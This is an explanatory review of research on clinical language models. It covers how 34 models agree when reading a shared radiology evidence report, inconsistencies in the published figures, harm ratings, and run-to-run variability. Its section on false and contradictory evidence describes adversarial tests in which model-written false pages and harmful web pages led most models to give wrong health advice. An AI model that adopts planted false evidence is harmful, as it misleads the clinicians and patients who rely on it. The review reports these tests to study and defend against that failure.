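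Some of the doctors' preferences may reflect presentation. Doctors tended to rate the longer answer as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. They typically spent about two minutes on each pair, which is hardly enough time to check the sources. OpenEvidence's largest lead was for source quality, but in the main analysis the doctors saw only the text of the answers, without the citations.

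Feng and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the NYU study's partly because the questions came from different sources. Theirs came from users of OpenEvidence, and the NYU questions came from users of a version of ChatGPT for organisations. Each study's results favoured the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions. Doctors may well use the two differently. Adam Rodman, a physician in Boston who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

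The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also disagreed on HealthBench, a public set of health questions that both used. Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence led there too, by 14 points for accuracy. The two teams tested different model versions and graded the answers differently. The NYU reviewers scored each answer separately on a fixed scale, while Feng's doctors compared two answers directly.

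Each side has accused the other of bias or reasonably could. OpenEvidence says the NYU researchers asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published their study after the company refused. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the 100-question test because the researchers had released only a sample of the questions.

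Neither result isolates the effect of search. Feng and colleagues switched on web search for all three general models, so every system could look things up. OpenEvidence may have done better because of its sources, its instructions, its underlying model or the layout of its answers. To measure the effect of search, researchers would have to give the same model the same questions with web search on and off, as Vollmer and colleagues did with their guideline.

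## Agreement between models that read the same evidence

Comparisons of clinical products test which system gives better answers. A hospital that may change models without telling its doctors also needs to know whether the new model would give the same answers as the old one. Farajiamiri and colleagues measured this agreement with 34 models, the 169 radiology questions and the evidence reports from RaR.

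Each model answered every question once without search and once with the shared report, which gave 11,492 answers, or 68 per question. The researchers chose two main outcomes in advance: how much the models disagreed on a question and how many got it right. They treated the other results as exploratory.

The preprint appeared in March 2026, and the journal *Patterns* published a revised version in August with the same main totals. The journal version adds the 15-model comparison with conventional retrieval, explains an odd choice in counting majorities, and warns more firmly that the 34 models are not independent.

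### Three measures for one question

Each of the three measures applies to a single question. Let *N* be the number of models, here 34, and *n*(*o*) the number that chose option *o*. For model *i*, *c*(*i*) is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Cross-model robustness is the share of models that are right:

*R* = [*c*(1) + *c*(2) + … + *c*(*N*)] / *N*

The majority fraction is the share that picks the most popular option, right or wrong:

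*M* = largest *n*(*o*) / *N*

Answer entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*o*) ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) = *n*(*o*) / *N*

The sum runs over the answer options, and an option that no model chose adds nothing. *H* is zero when all models choose the same option. Its maximum, when the models split evenly, is ln 4 (about 1.39) for four options and ln 5 (about 1.61) for five. If 33 models agree and one differs, *H* is (33/34) × ln(34/33) + (1/34) × ln 34, or 0.13. The formula in the paper uses "log" without giving a base, but the printed values fit the natural logarithm.

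*M* and *H* are related but not identical. If 20 of the 34 models choose one option, *M* is 0.59 however the other 14 answer. *H* is 0.68 if those 14 all choose the same alternative, and 1.13 if they split five, five and four.

Only *R* depends on which option is right. *M* is never smaller than *R*. The two are equal when the most popular option is right, and *R* is at most 1 − *M* when it is wrong. With 34 models, at least nine must choose the same option if there are four options, and at least seven if there are five. *M* is therefore at least 0.26 with four options and 0.21 with five.

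### Two questions with opposite results

The supplement to the preprint lists these measures for the first ten questions of each set. Two questions from Benchmark-RadQA show how much results can differ with the same report design.

| | Question 2, no search | Question 2, with report | Question 5, no search | Question 5, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the right answer, out of 34 | 20 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
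| *R* | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| *M* | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| *H* | 1.05 | 0.13 | 1.02 | 0.90 |

On question 2, the models' answers were spread over the options before they read the report. A split of 21, 6, 5 and 2 would give the listed *H* of 1.05. After reading the report, all but one chose the right answer. If a hospital ran one model from the panel, picked at random, and then replaced it with another, the chance that both were right on this question would be 34% without search and 94% with the report.

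On question 5, the report also brought the models closer together. The number of models choosing the most popular option rose from 17 to 22, and *H* fell a little. A developer who tracked only *M* and *H* would have recorded an improvement, but the number of right answers fell from 15 to 6 because the most popular option changed from the right one to a wrong one. The chance that both the old model and its replacement are right fell from 19% to 3%.

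(*M* and *R* should be equal on question 2 without search, since the majority was right. The small gap between them is one of several discrepancies in the printed figures, which come up below.)

### Results over all 169 questions

| | No search | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Median *H* | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Mean *R* | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Median *R* | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Questions that at least 80% of models got right | 50% | 72% |
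| Questions that 40% to 80% got right | 41% | 17% |
| Questions that fewer than 40% got right | 9% | 11% |
| Median *M* | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Questions with a right majority | 153 | 149 |

The models disagreed with one another much less when they had the report. On a typical question, 29 of them chose the same option without search, and 33 did with the report. *H* fell on 115 questions, rose on 31 and stayed the same on 23.

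Mean *R* over the questions equals average accuracy over the models, because both divide the total number of right answers by 5,746, the number of answers in each condition. The rise in mean *R* is therefore less of a separate finding than it may seem. The number of right answers rose from 4,269 to 4,664. The journal version describes the gain as about one more correct model per question, but 395 more right answers over 169 questions is 2.3 per question.

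The report emptied the middle band of *R*, where the answer depended heavily on which model was running. Most of those questions moved up into the band that nearly all models got right, and a few moved down, slightly enlarging the band that most models got wrong. The share of questions in the top band rose more on Board-RadQA (from 54% to 85%) than on Benchmark-RadQA (from 47% to 63%).

Farajiamiri and colleagues count *R* as unchanged on 112 questions because it stayed in the same band, but *R* can change within a band. The first Benchmark-RadQA question counts as unchanged, although no model answered it correctly without search and seven did with the report.

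With the report, the majority was right on 149 questions instead of 153, a difference too small to show that reports make majorities worse. The average model gained almost seven percentage points, but the majority didn't improve because most of the extra right answers came on questions it already got right. On question 2, 13 more models answered correctly with the report, but the majority was already right without it. On question 5, the right answer narrowly won the vote without the report and lost with it.

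Agreement grew on 106 questions, and the majority was right on 95 of these (about 90%). The majority was also right on about 90% of all questions without search, so an increase in agreement gave almost no information about whether the answer was right. The majority was wrong on the other 11 questions, but not all of these cases show harm. In one, the first Benchmark-RadQA question, the leading wrong answer gained three models while the right answer gained seven.

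The level of agreement is more informative than the change in it. On Benchmark-RadQA with the report, the typical correct majority included 96% of the models and the typical wrong majority included 67%. Without search, the figures were 85% and 58%. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning with or without the report. A doctor who uses a single model cannot see this disagreement, so a hospital that wanted to use the signal would have to put each question to several models.

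Farajiamiri and colleagues also report a strong rank correlation between *M* and *R*, 0.88 without search and 0.87 with the report, where 1 means that the two measures put the questions in the same order. Much of this correlation follows from the definitions, because *M* and *R* are equal whenever the majority is right, and the majority was right nine times out of ten.

The length of an answer was no guide to whether it was right. Without search, the median right answer had 280 tokens and the median wrong one 256, and a randomly chosen right answer was longer than a randomly chosen wrong one about 52% of the time. With the report, the medians were 660 and 668, and even this slight difference disappeared. The researchers pooled the answers of all 34 models, so we can't tell from their comparison whether a particular model writes more than usual when it is wrong. But these results give doctors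 no reason to trust a longer explanation more.

### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the printed values of *M* are impossible. For example, the supplement gives Board-RadQA 9 an *M* of 0.06 and an *R* of 0.91 with the report. If both were correct, 31 models would have chosen the right answer, but only two would have chosen the most popular answer.

The journal version contains the explanation. Benchmark-RadQA has four options per question and Board-RadQA has five, and the researchers counted majorities only over the four shared options, leaving out option E. The right answer to Board-RadQA 9 was evidently E. The count excluded the 31 models that chose it, so the two votes for the next option became the majority and were marked wrong. The listed *H* of 0.35 matches votes of 31, 2 and 1, so the researchers seem to have included option E when they calculated entropy.

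The researchers expect the omission of option E to have only a minor effect, since E is the right answer to just three questions. Three questions out of 169 can barely move the median *M*, but they matter more for the number of wrong majorities, because there are so few. On Board-RadQA the researchers list four wrong majorities without search and six with the report. The four have a median *M* of 0.15, which is below the possible minimum, so at least some of them must come from the missing option. If the majority was right on all three questions with answer E, the totals become 156 right majorities without search and 152 with the report, which is still a difference of four.

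The average entropy is also wrong. The mean *H* with the report is 0.20 on Board-RadQA and 0.38 on Benchmark-RadQA, but the figure for both sets together is 0.40, which is higher than either mean and so can't be their average. Weighting the two means by number of questions gives 0.31, which also fits the reported average fall of 0.19 from 0.50. The corrected figure makes the fall in disagreement larger, so the error doesn't weaken the conclusion.

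The results for *R* are better supported. The raw counts of 4,269 and 4,664 correct answers give the reported values of 0.743 and 0.812, and the 34 models' individual scores add up to the same two totals.

One discrepancy does concern *R*. On Board-RadQA 1 without search, *M* is 1.00 and *H* is zero, so all 34 models chose the same option. The researchers mark that option as right but count only 31 models as correct. The supplement lists 20 questions in two conditions, or 40 cases. In 35 of these, the researchers mark the majority option as right, so *M* and *R* should be equal. In 12 of the 35, *M* is larger than *R* by one to nine models.

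The marking method may be the reason. An automatic check first sorted the responses into right and wrong. For each response marked wrong, a program then took the last option named as the model's choice. If that option was the right one, the response would count as a vote for the right answer in *M* and as an error in *R*. The paper doesn't discuss such cases, so this is a guess, although it fits the numbers.

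The discrepancies matter because they affect more answers without search (29) than with the report (11). If the option counts are correct and the marks are wrong, *R* without search is too low, and some of the gain from the report comes from a difference in marking. On these 20 questions, the gain would shrink from 69 additional right answers to 51. The other 149 questions may be different, and when the researchers checked 100 responses by hand, they agreed with the automatic marking every time. The gain in *R* is probably real but may be somewhat smaller than reported.

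### Why a shared report produces agreement

Without search, models disagree mainly because they learned different things in training. With search, every prompt includes the same report. If models give the report any weight, their answers will move in the same direction and agree more, whether or not that direction is right. Some of the increase in agreement therefore results from the study design.

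Suppose 34 models are split among four options, of which A is correct. For each option, half the models that chose it then switch to whichever option the report seems to support, and the rest keep their answers.

| | A (right) | B | C | D | *R* | *M* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 20 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| Report points to A | 27 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
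| Report points to B | 10 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

*M* rises and *H* falls in both cases, even though the second report halves the number of right answers. Lower entropy shows that the models use the report, but only *R* shows whether using it helps. Mean *R* rose with the real reports, so they must have favoured the correct answer more often than not. RaR's reports are meant to be neutral between the options, but the evidence in a report can still favour one diagnosis even if the conclusion is neutral.

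The 15-model comparison fits this account. Conventional retrieval lowered median *H* from 0.70 to 0.57, and the report lowered it to 0.35. The average fall in *H* was similar at each step, at 0.11 and then 0.10. Conventional retrieval clearly made the models agree more, but its gain in *R* was small enough to be chance, so the passages may not have made the models more accurate.

When every model gets the same report, it is unclear why they agree. The most useful missing control would give each model its own report, from a separate search or a different orchestrator. If the models still agreed, the agreement would come from the medical evidence that several independent searches had found, whereas a return to disagreement would mean the original agreement came from sharing one text.

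The study has no condition with a deliberately misleading report, which would show how many models abandon a right answer when the text points elsewhere. Doctors would want to know this before relying on the system. Like the 25-model study, the study also has no condition with an unrelated text of the same length. Because the researchers collected only one answer per model and condition, some of the apparent disagreement between models may be variation in a single model's answers.

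### Voting needs independent errors

A hospital could try to guard against one model's errors by asking several models and taking the majority answer. How well this works depends on whether the models make mistakes on the same questions.

If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). A majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, they vote unanimously on every question, and the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one model. If their errors coincide on half of the questions and are independent on the other half, the vote is right 84.8% of the time.

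Voting helps only on questions where one model is wrong and the other two are right. A shared report can remove some of these questions by correcting the model that was wrong or by misleading the other two.

The models in this study were far from independent even before they read the reports. If 34 independent models were each right 74% of the time, their majority would be right on about 99.8% of questions, and we would expect fewer than one wrong majority in 169 questions. The panel had 16 wrong majorities, or 13 if the three questions with answer E are counting errors. Some questions are hard for every model, and some may have a disputable reference answer.

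Many of the models are also related, with 22 of the 34 coming from four families. Seven are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, six derive from Meta's Llama, five come from OpenAI, and four are versions of Google's Gemma, including two with medical training. Related models may have learned from the same data and can have the same gaps, so Farajiamiri and colleagues warn that *R* and *M* are specific to this panel. With fewer small models, for instance, *R* would have been higher in both conditions.

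Even so, voting helped a great deal without search. The majority was right on 153 questions (91%), while the average model was right on 74%. The best single model without search, DeepSeek-R1, got 148 questions right, and the best model with the report, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 154. With the report, the majority was right on 88% of the questions and the average model on 81%, so the advantage of voting fell from 16 percentage points to seven.

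This is what we would expect if the report made each model more accurate but also made their errors more alike, since the two effects can cancel out in a majority vote. Three models with 74% accuracy and independent errors reach 83% by voting, while three models with 81% accuracy that always make the same mistakes stay at 81%, so voting accuracy can fall slightly even when every model improves.

A shared report helps a hospital that runs one model at a time and sometimes replaces it, because on most questions the replacement is more likely to give the same right answer. If the hospital already takes a vote among several models, these results give no reason to expect a benefit. However, few hospitals would run 34 models for each question, and the researchers do not report how well a vote among three or five would do.

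Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest that future systems could vary the retrieval between models, so that one poor report doesn't reach all of them. Each model could then gain from the evidence while sharing fewer errors with the others. Nobody has tested this on the radiology questions. The separate searches might also return the same few Radiopaedia pages, and the models would then still share most of their evidence.

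## Questions that many models get wrong together

The shared report made the 34 models more accurate on average, but most of them were wrong on a few questions. A robustness collapse is a steep fall in *R* once the models have read the report, and it can be a sign that the report made their answers worse. In a high-consensus failure, at least 80% of the models agree and fewer than 40% are right. This describes their answers in only one condition, so they may have been just as wrong without search.

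A fall in *R* and a high-consensus failure do not always occur together. On question 5 of Benchmark-RadQA, *R* fell by more than half, but only 22 models chose the leading wrong option, too few for a high-consensus failure. On question 65 of the same set, one model was right in each condition and *R* did not fall, but nearly all the other models chose the same wrong option.

### How often and how far the share of right answers fell

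Farajiamiri and colleagues counted a decrease when a question moved to a lower band of *R* (high is 0.8 or above, medium is 0.4 to just under 0.8, and low is below 0.4). The main text of their preprint lists 10 decreases, 45 increases and 111 unchanged questions, which add up to 166 instead of 169. The supplement lists nine decreases on Benchmark-RadQA and three on Board-RadQA, or 12 in total. Twelve is probably correct, because 12 decreases, 45 increases and 112 unchanged questions add up to 169.

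Neither figure counts collapses, because the researchers set no minimum size for a collapse and a question can drop a band when just two models change their answers. On Benchmark-RadQA, the falls ranged from 0.06 (two models) to 0.50 (17 models).

The mismatch between marks and votes can also move a question to a lower band. Question 6 dropped from medium to low because the number of answers marked right fell from 16 to 11. According to the vote counts, 21 models chose the right option without search and 20 did with the report, which would have kept the question in the medium band.

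The largest fall in the share of models answering a question correctly is 0.79 in the main text and 0.74 in the supplement, or about 27 and 25 of the 34 models. The supplement's example is a Board-RadQA question that it describes as moving from medium to low. The medium band ends at 27 models, so 25 to 27 models must have answered correctly without search, and at most two with the report. A hospital using one of these models would probably have gotten the right answer to this question without the report and a wrong one with it.

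This question is the most likely case of retrieval causing harm, but the preprint doesn't describe the question. To find the cause, the researchers would have to check the report for false or one-sided statements, correct any they found and run the models again.

The low band rose from 9% to 11% of questions, a change of about four questions that could easily be due to chance. Still, the report did not shrink the group of questions that most models fail.

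### Three questions with a wrong consensus

The researchers found one high-consensus failure without search and three with the report, all on Benchmark-RadQA. The table shows the researchers' percentages as numbers of models.

| Question and condition | Chose the leading wrong option | Chose the right option | Chose another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, no search | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 65, with the report | 28 | 1 | 5 |
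| 60, with the report | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| 59, with the report | 28 | 0 | 6 |

Question 65 describes a patient with two lesions. A biopsy of the one in the lung had shown cancer from the digestive tract. Most models answered that the patient had a metastasis of rectal cancer in the chest wall, citing the biopsy as decisive. The reference answer was encapsulated fat necrosis, a harmless lump of dead fat. According to Farajiamiri and colleagues, the models assumed that the question was about the biopsied lesion and stopped considering benign diagnoses. Since 32 models made this mistake without search, the report can't have introduced it. The report didn't correct the mistake either, because the models that dropped the metastasis answer chose other wrong options.

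In question 60, a patient with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, had a sudden drop in blood pressure right after major orthopaedic surgery. A scan showed blockages in the arteries of both lungs. Most models chose a blood clot, which is the usual cause after an operation and is more common in people with cancer. The reference answer was a tumour embolism, in which fragments of the tumour block the arteries. The researchers acknowledge that the description contained nothing to tell the two apart. A doctor with only this text could reasonably have chosen the clot, so the question itself may be flawed.

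*CLADE* (2026), a study of incomplete evidence, tested models in a similar position by comparing pages that left out the answer with pages that named only the broader category it belonged to. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time when the page left the answer out, but 55.3% of the time when the page gave the category. Two other small models showed the same pattern. When models did answer from a category alone, they were right 45% to 59% of the time, compared with 84% to 95% when the page named the answer. In question 60, the scan also gave only the category (something was blocking the arteries) and not the material, and the multiple-choice format did not let the models decline.

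Both explanations trace the error to cues in the question, so these two cases do not show that retrieval caused the failure. The evidence is weaker for question 60, because it met the definition only with the report and the preprint doesn't give the votes without search. The report may have strengthened an existing preference for the clot. The researchers offer no explanation for question 59, which no model got right with the report.

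All three cases with the report have exactly 28 wrong votes, the smallest number that reaches 80% of the 34 models. If one of those models had voted differently on each question, the count would have been zero instead of three. The question about the boy with nosebleeds, on which all 25 models in the earlier study chose the same wrong diagnosis, is probably either question 59 or one that fell just short of the threshold, with 25 to 27 wrong votes.

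The list of high-consensus failures may also be missing a question. On the Board-RadQA question with the largest fall, at least 32 models were wrong with the report, yet the question isn't listed. The models may have spread over several wrong options, or many may have chosen option E, which the researchers left out when they counted majorities. In the second case, the question should be on the list.

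Three cases in 169 questions is 1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 5.1%, or about 60 to 510 such failures in 10,000 similar questions. This range holds only if the 169 questions are a random sample of the questions doctors would ask, which they aren't. The single case without search is 0.6%, with an interval of about 0.1% to 3.3%, so the two ranges overlap widely. The difference between the two counts comes entirely from questions 59 and 60. If the report had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, two changes would go in the same direction half the time.

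### How harmful the wrong answers were

In the abstract of the preprint, Farajiamiri and colleagues write that 72% of "572 incorrect outputs" were of moderate or high clinical severity. This sounds like a finding about the models' mistakes, but 572 is the number of wrong options in the two question sets:

104 × 3 + 65 × 4 = 312 + 260 = 572.

The models made 1,477 errors without search and 1,082 with the report. The mix-up is clear in the supplement, which lists four "incorrect model outputs" for each of Board-RadQA questions 5, 6 and 7, although all 34 models answered them correctly in both conditions.

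Three radiologists, one of them still in training, rated how much harm would probably follow if a doctor made each wrong option the final diagnosis. They did not know which options the models had chosen. Their ratings therefore show how dangerous the wrong options were, and a dangerous option that no model picked counts as much as one that 28 models picked. To measure how severe the models' errors were, the researchers would have to weight each option by the number of models that chose it, with and without the report. The methods section describes linking the ratings to the collapses and the high-consensus failures, but the results do not include this analysis.

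The ratings are also unreliable. The raters' observed agreement was 0.35, compared with 0.34 expected by chance. This gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.02, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The way the researchers combined the ratings makes the 72% look more meaningful than it is. They used the label that at least two of the three raters had chosen, or "moderate" when all three differed. Of the 27 possible combinations of labels, 7 come out as low, 7 as high and 13 as moderate. Raters picking at random would therefore produce a moderate or high label about 74% of the time, almost the same as the published figure.

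The radiologists were presumably not guessing, but the harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on what happens next, such as whether a follow-up scan would reveal the mistake, and the options don't include that information. A hospital can learn almost nothing from the 72% about how dangerous the models' errors are, or whether the report makes them more or less dangerous.

### False and contradictory evidence

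RaR searched only a peer-reviewed site, so the radiology studies don't show what happens when the evidence is plainly false. Other researchers have tested this by giving models false documents.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The models were given one real web page at a time, which expert assessors had labelled as helpful or harmful. The study also used false pages that a language model had written to argue for the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the medical evidence on 27 general health questions, asked in neutral terms.

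| Model | No page | Helpful page | Harmful web page | False page written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 1.3 |

Without a page, the best model scored 26 points higher than the worst. With a harmful web page, all six scored between 34% and 43%, and with the model-written pages almost every answer was wrong. Choosing the strongest of these models would therefore not have protected a hospital. Farajiamiri and colleagues worry about this kind of synchronised error, and here the pages clearly caused it, because the same models had mostly answered correctly without them.

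The subject of the question made a large difference. On 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments, GPT-5's score fell only from 86.3% to 80.2% with a harmful web page. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models more heavily against misinformation about the pandemic. If so, resistance to misinformation about a well-known controversy is weak evidence of resistance to misinformation about an obscure treatment. Even on COVID-19, GPT-5 scored only 31.1% with the model-written pages.

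These averages don't show how often a model gives up a right answer. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 81 yes-or-no health questions and 920 pairs of web pages that took opposite positions. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 58.7% of its correct unaided answers when given the page with the wrong position. Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with extra medical training, abandoned 31.9%. Other figures in the paper imply rates of about 52% and 29%, a similar gap. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.5% with the wrong page, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 80.2% to 42.3%.

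The prompts probably made these results worse. Zhang and colleagues told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that repeated a false claim from a page was following its instructions. The two studies also overlap because both drew questions and pages from the 2021 health-misinformation contest run by NIST, the US standards agency.

Contradictory evidence did less damage than false evidence alone. When GPT-4o received both a correct page and a wrong one, it was right 94.5% of the time if the correct page came first and 81.1% if the wrong page came first. The small models handled contradiction less well. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.6% and 54.4% in the same two orders, below the 77.9% it scored with no page.

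### Outdated recommendations

A hospital's files are more likely to contain an old guideline than a deliberately false document. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and another language model judged the answers.

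The models recognised nearly all of the revisions but often failed to apply them fully. For example, an answer might include a guideline's new recommendation for a drug but omit the restriction to patients with good kidney function. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0% of the revisions and fully applied 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised 90.8% and fully applied 58.5%.

Most of these failures were omissions and other partial errors. Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice in only 5.9% of its answers. The rate was 10.7% when the new guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation and 3.0% when it had added a new one. Incomplete answers can still be dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong. Zeng and colleagues chose a sample with many failures, so these numbers don't give the overall error rate.

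### Safeguards against shared errors

Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest running a separate search for each model and checking the evidence for conflicts before giving it to every model. They tested neither. Separate searches would help only with errors that come from the report, so they would do little for question 65, which the models got wrong without any search. Suppose one search in 20 misleads any model that reads the result. With a shared report, three models would all be misled on 5% of questions. With three independent searches, at least two of the models would be misled on about 0.7%. That share would be higher if the searches returned the same pages.

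Amirshahi and colleagues tested a related approach, putting several sources in one prompt. On general health questions worded to hint at the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% when given only a model-written false page. Adding a helpful page raised the score to between 39% and 45%, still far below the 92.5% it scored with no page. Given ten passages, it was nearly always right when eight were helpful, but scored 4% when eight were model-written and false. Mixing sources therefore protects a model only if most of the sources are good.

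Warning models about poor evidence has had mixed results. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised guideline, answers with outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3% and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share that fully applied the revision hardly changed. Telling models to decline when the evidence looks doubtful seems less promising. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested such instructions on three small models with factual questions. Of the 2,350 answers the models gave after reading a misleading passage, 59.6% repeated the planted answer and 4.3% were right.

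Models sometimes report that evidence is missing. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B often stated that the guideline excerpts did not contain the answer. Retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores overall. When questions with such statements were excluded, retrieval improved Llama's answers to complex questions but still worsened its answers to simple ones. A hospital could use these statements as a signal to search again or to use the model's answer without retrieval.

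A model's own confidence is a less reliable warning. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was nearly certain of its answers whether the page it read was right or wrong. When asked whether mobile phones cause cancer, it answered no with a probability of 0.72, then switched to yes with 0.87 after reading a false page. Meditron3-8B kept the right answer, but the probability it gave that answer fell from 0.74 to 0.59, which did serve as a warning.

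Comparing the answers with and without the report takes little extra computation, because the unaided answer needs no search. Wind and colleagues did not test this comparison as a safeguard, but the counts from their 25-model study allow an estimate. On the 104 questions, a program that flagged every change would have flagged the 375 answers that the report corrected and the 179 that it spoiled, or at least 21% of all answers. But about two-thirds of those flags would have been on answers that the report had corrected, so a doctor who always went back to the unaided answer would have lost more correct answers than they gained.

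The comparison would also miss most errors. The models gave 658 wrong answers with the report, and 479 of these had also been wrong without search. The program would flag one of those 479 only if the model had switched from one wrong option to another. It would catch nearly all errors in a collapse but few in a case like question 65.

The program should make this comparison itself, without showing the model its earlier answer. In one test by Pagadala and colleagues, models received a wrong suggestion and evidence that neither supported nor contradicted it. When they settled on an answer, they repeated the suggestion 58.6% of the time if it was tentative and 81.8% of the time if it was confident.

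The remaining safeguard is a clinician. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a person authorise any action with clinical consequences, and that systems record their steps and make their sources traceable. It is an ethics review and doesn't test whether these measures reduce errors.

A hospital would also have to decide which answers to refer to a clinician. Disagreement between models is an obvious trigger, and the radiology results suggest how well it might work. With the report, at least 80% of the models chose the right option on about 122 of the 169 questions and the same wrong option on three. Referring the others would have sent a clinician about 44 questions, including 14 of the 17 that the majority got wrong, assuming that the majority was right on the three questions whose answer was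 option E. The clinician would not have seen the three questions on which at least 80% of the models agreed on a wrong option.

How well referral works also depends on what the clinician sees. Even with RaR's reports, the radiologist in the study by Wind and colleagues got about a third of the 104 questions wrong. A good report can correct a clinician's error, as it did with the boy's lung nodule. But a clinician who reads only a misleading report may make the same mistake as the models. The clinician would need the scans, the patient's record and the original sources to have a fair chance of noticing the error.

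## Repeated runs and reworded questions

A clinician who reviews an answer usually sees a single run of the system, and a second run on the same question might give a different answer. The radiology studies by Wind and colleagues and Farajiamiri and colleagues can't show how often that happens, because each model answered each question only once per condition. In a second run of the whole system, the orchestrator could also have worded its searches differently and written a different report.

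Wind and colleagues describe their answers as reproducible, but they don't report repeating any questions to confirm this. According to Farajiamiri and colleagues, users can't adjust the randomness of OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, so those models' answers probably still varied somewhat. GPT-5's answers may also vary because, as Wind and colleagues note, it passes each question to one of several underlying models.

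### Why the same question can get different answers

The most familiar cause is sampling. A model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*) / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*) / *T*)

Here *z*(*i*) is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over all tokens, and *T* is the temperature, which the user can usually set. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Suppose a model is about to name the mass in the left atrium and, at a temperature of 1, gives "myxoma" a probability of 60% and "clot" 40%. At 0.7 the probabilities are 64% and 36%, and at 0.1 they are 98% and 2%. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

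Answers can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server with many users processes their requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in two small open models by sending the same request 20 times for each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting. When the server handled one request at a time, every combination gave 20 identical texts. When other requests shared the server, four of the 12 gave more than one text. In one case, the texts recommended the same action but disagreed about the kind of shock the patient was in.

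A hospital that uses a commercial model cannot control the server it runs on. Some providers let users fix the random seed, and they also return a "system fingerprint", a label for the configuration that produced an answer. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* describes experiments in which answers with the same fingerprint still differed.

Search engines also add variation. The appendix to *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a research agent, describes a test that sent 100 queries to Google twice. When the two searches were almost simultaneous, they shared an average of 7.7 of their first ten results. When they were a week apart, they shared 6.0, and only 2.9 were in the same position. RaR searches a single site, which may make its results steadier, but Wind and colleagues did not test this.

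In a system with several steps, an early difference can affect everything after it, because each step depends on what the model has already written and read. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Suppose an agent takes five steps, and at each step a second run has a 95% chance of making the same choice as the first, provided that the two runs have matched so far. The chance that the whole path matches is

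0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77.

RaR can run up to 16 searches on a question with four options, and for 16 searches the same calculation gives 44%. The final answer will repeat more often than the search path, since different searches can lead to the same diagnosis.

The *DR Tulu* appendix also reports how much answers varied when GPT-4.1, in a system that runs its own searches, answered several question sets twice. Its final answers differed on 29.3% of 300 general-knowledge questions, though some of these may be the same answer worded differently. On 900 questions from HealthBench, the two scores for the same question differed by an average of 17.1 points. This is evidence that a system that searches can vary considerably on health questions. The appendix has no matching figure for GPT-4.1 without search, so it can't show whether search made the answers less consistent.

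### Medical questions asked more than once

Few studies repeat medical questions. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies of models that recommended cancer treatment, and only nine had asked a model the same questions more than once. Consistency varied widely. In one study of 362 patients with breast cancer, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time in a study of head and neck cancer. Only three of the 31 studies fully reported settings such as temperature, so differences in settings could explain part of the gap. Vollmer and colleagues also repeated their questions about oral cavity cancer but did not report how well the answers agreed.

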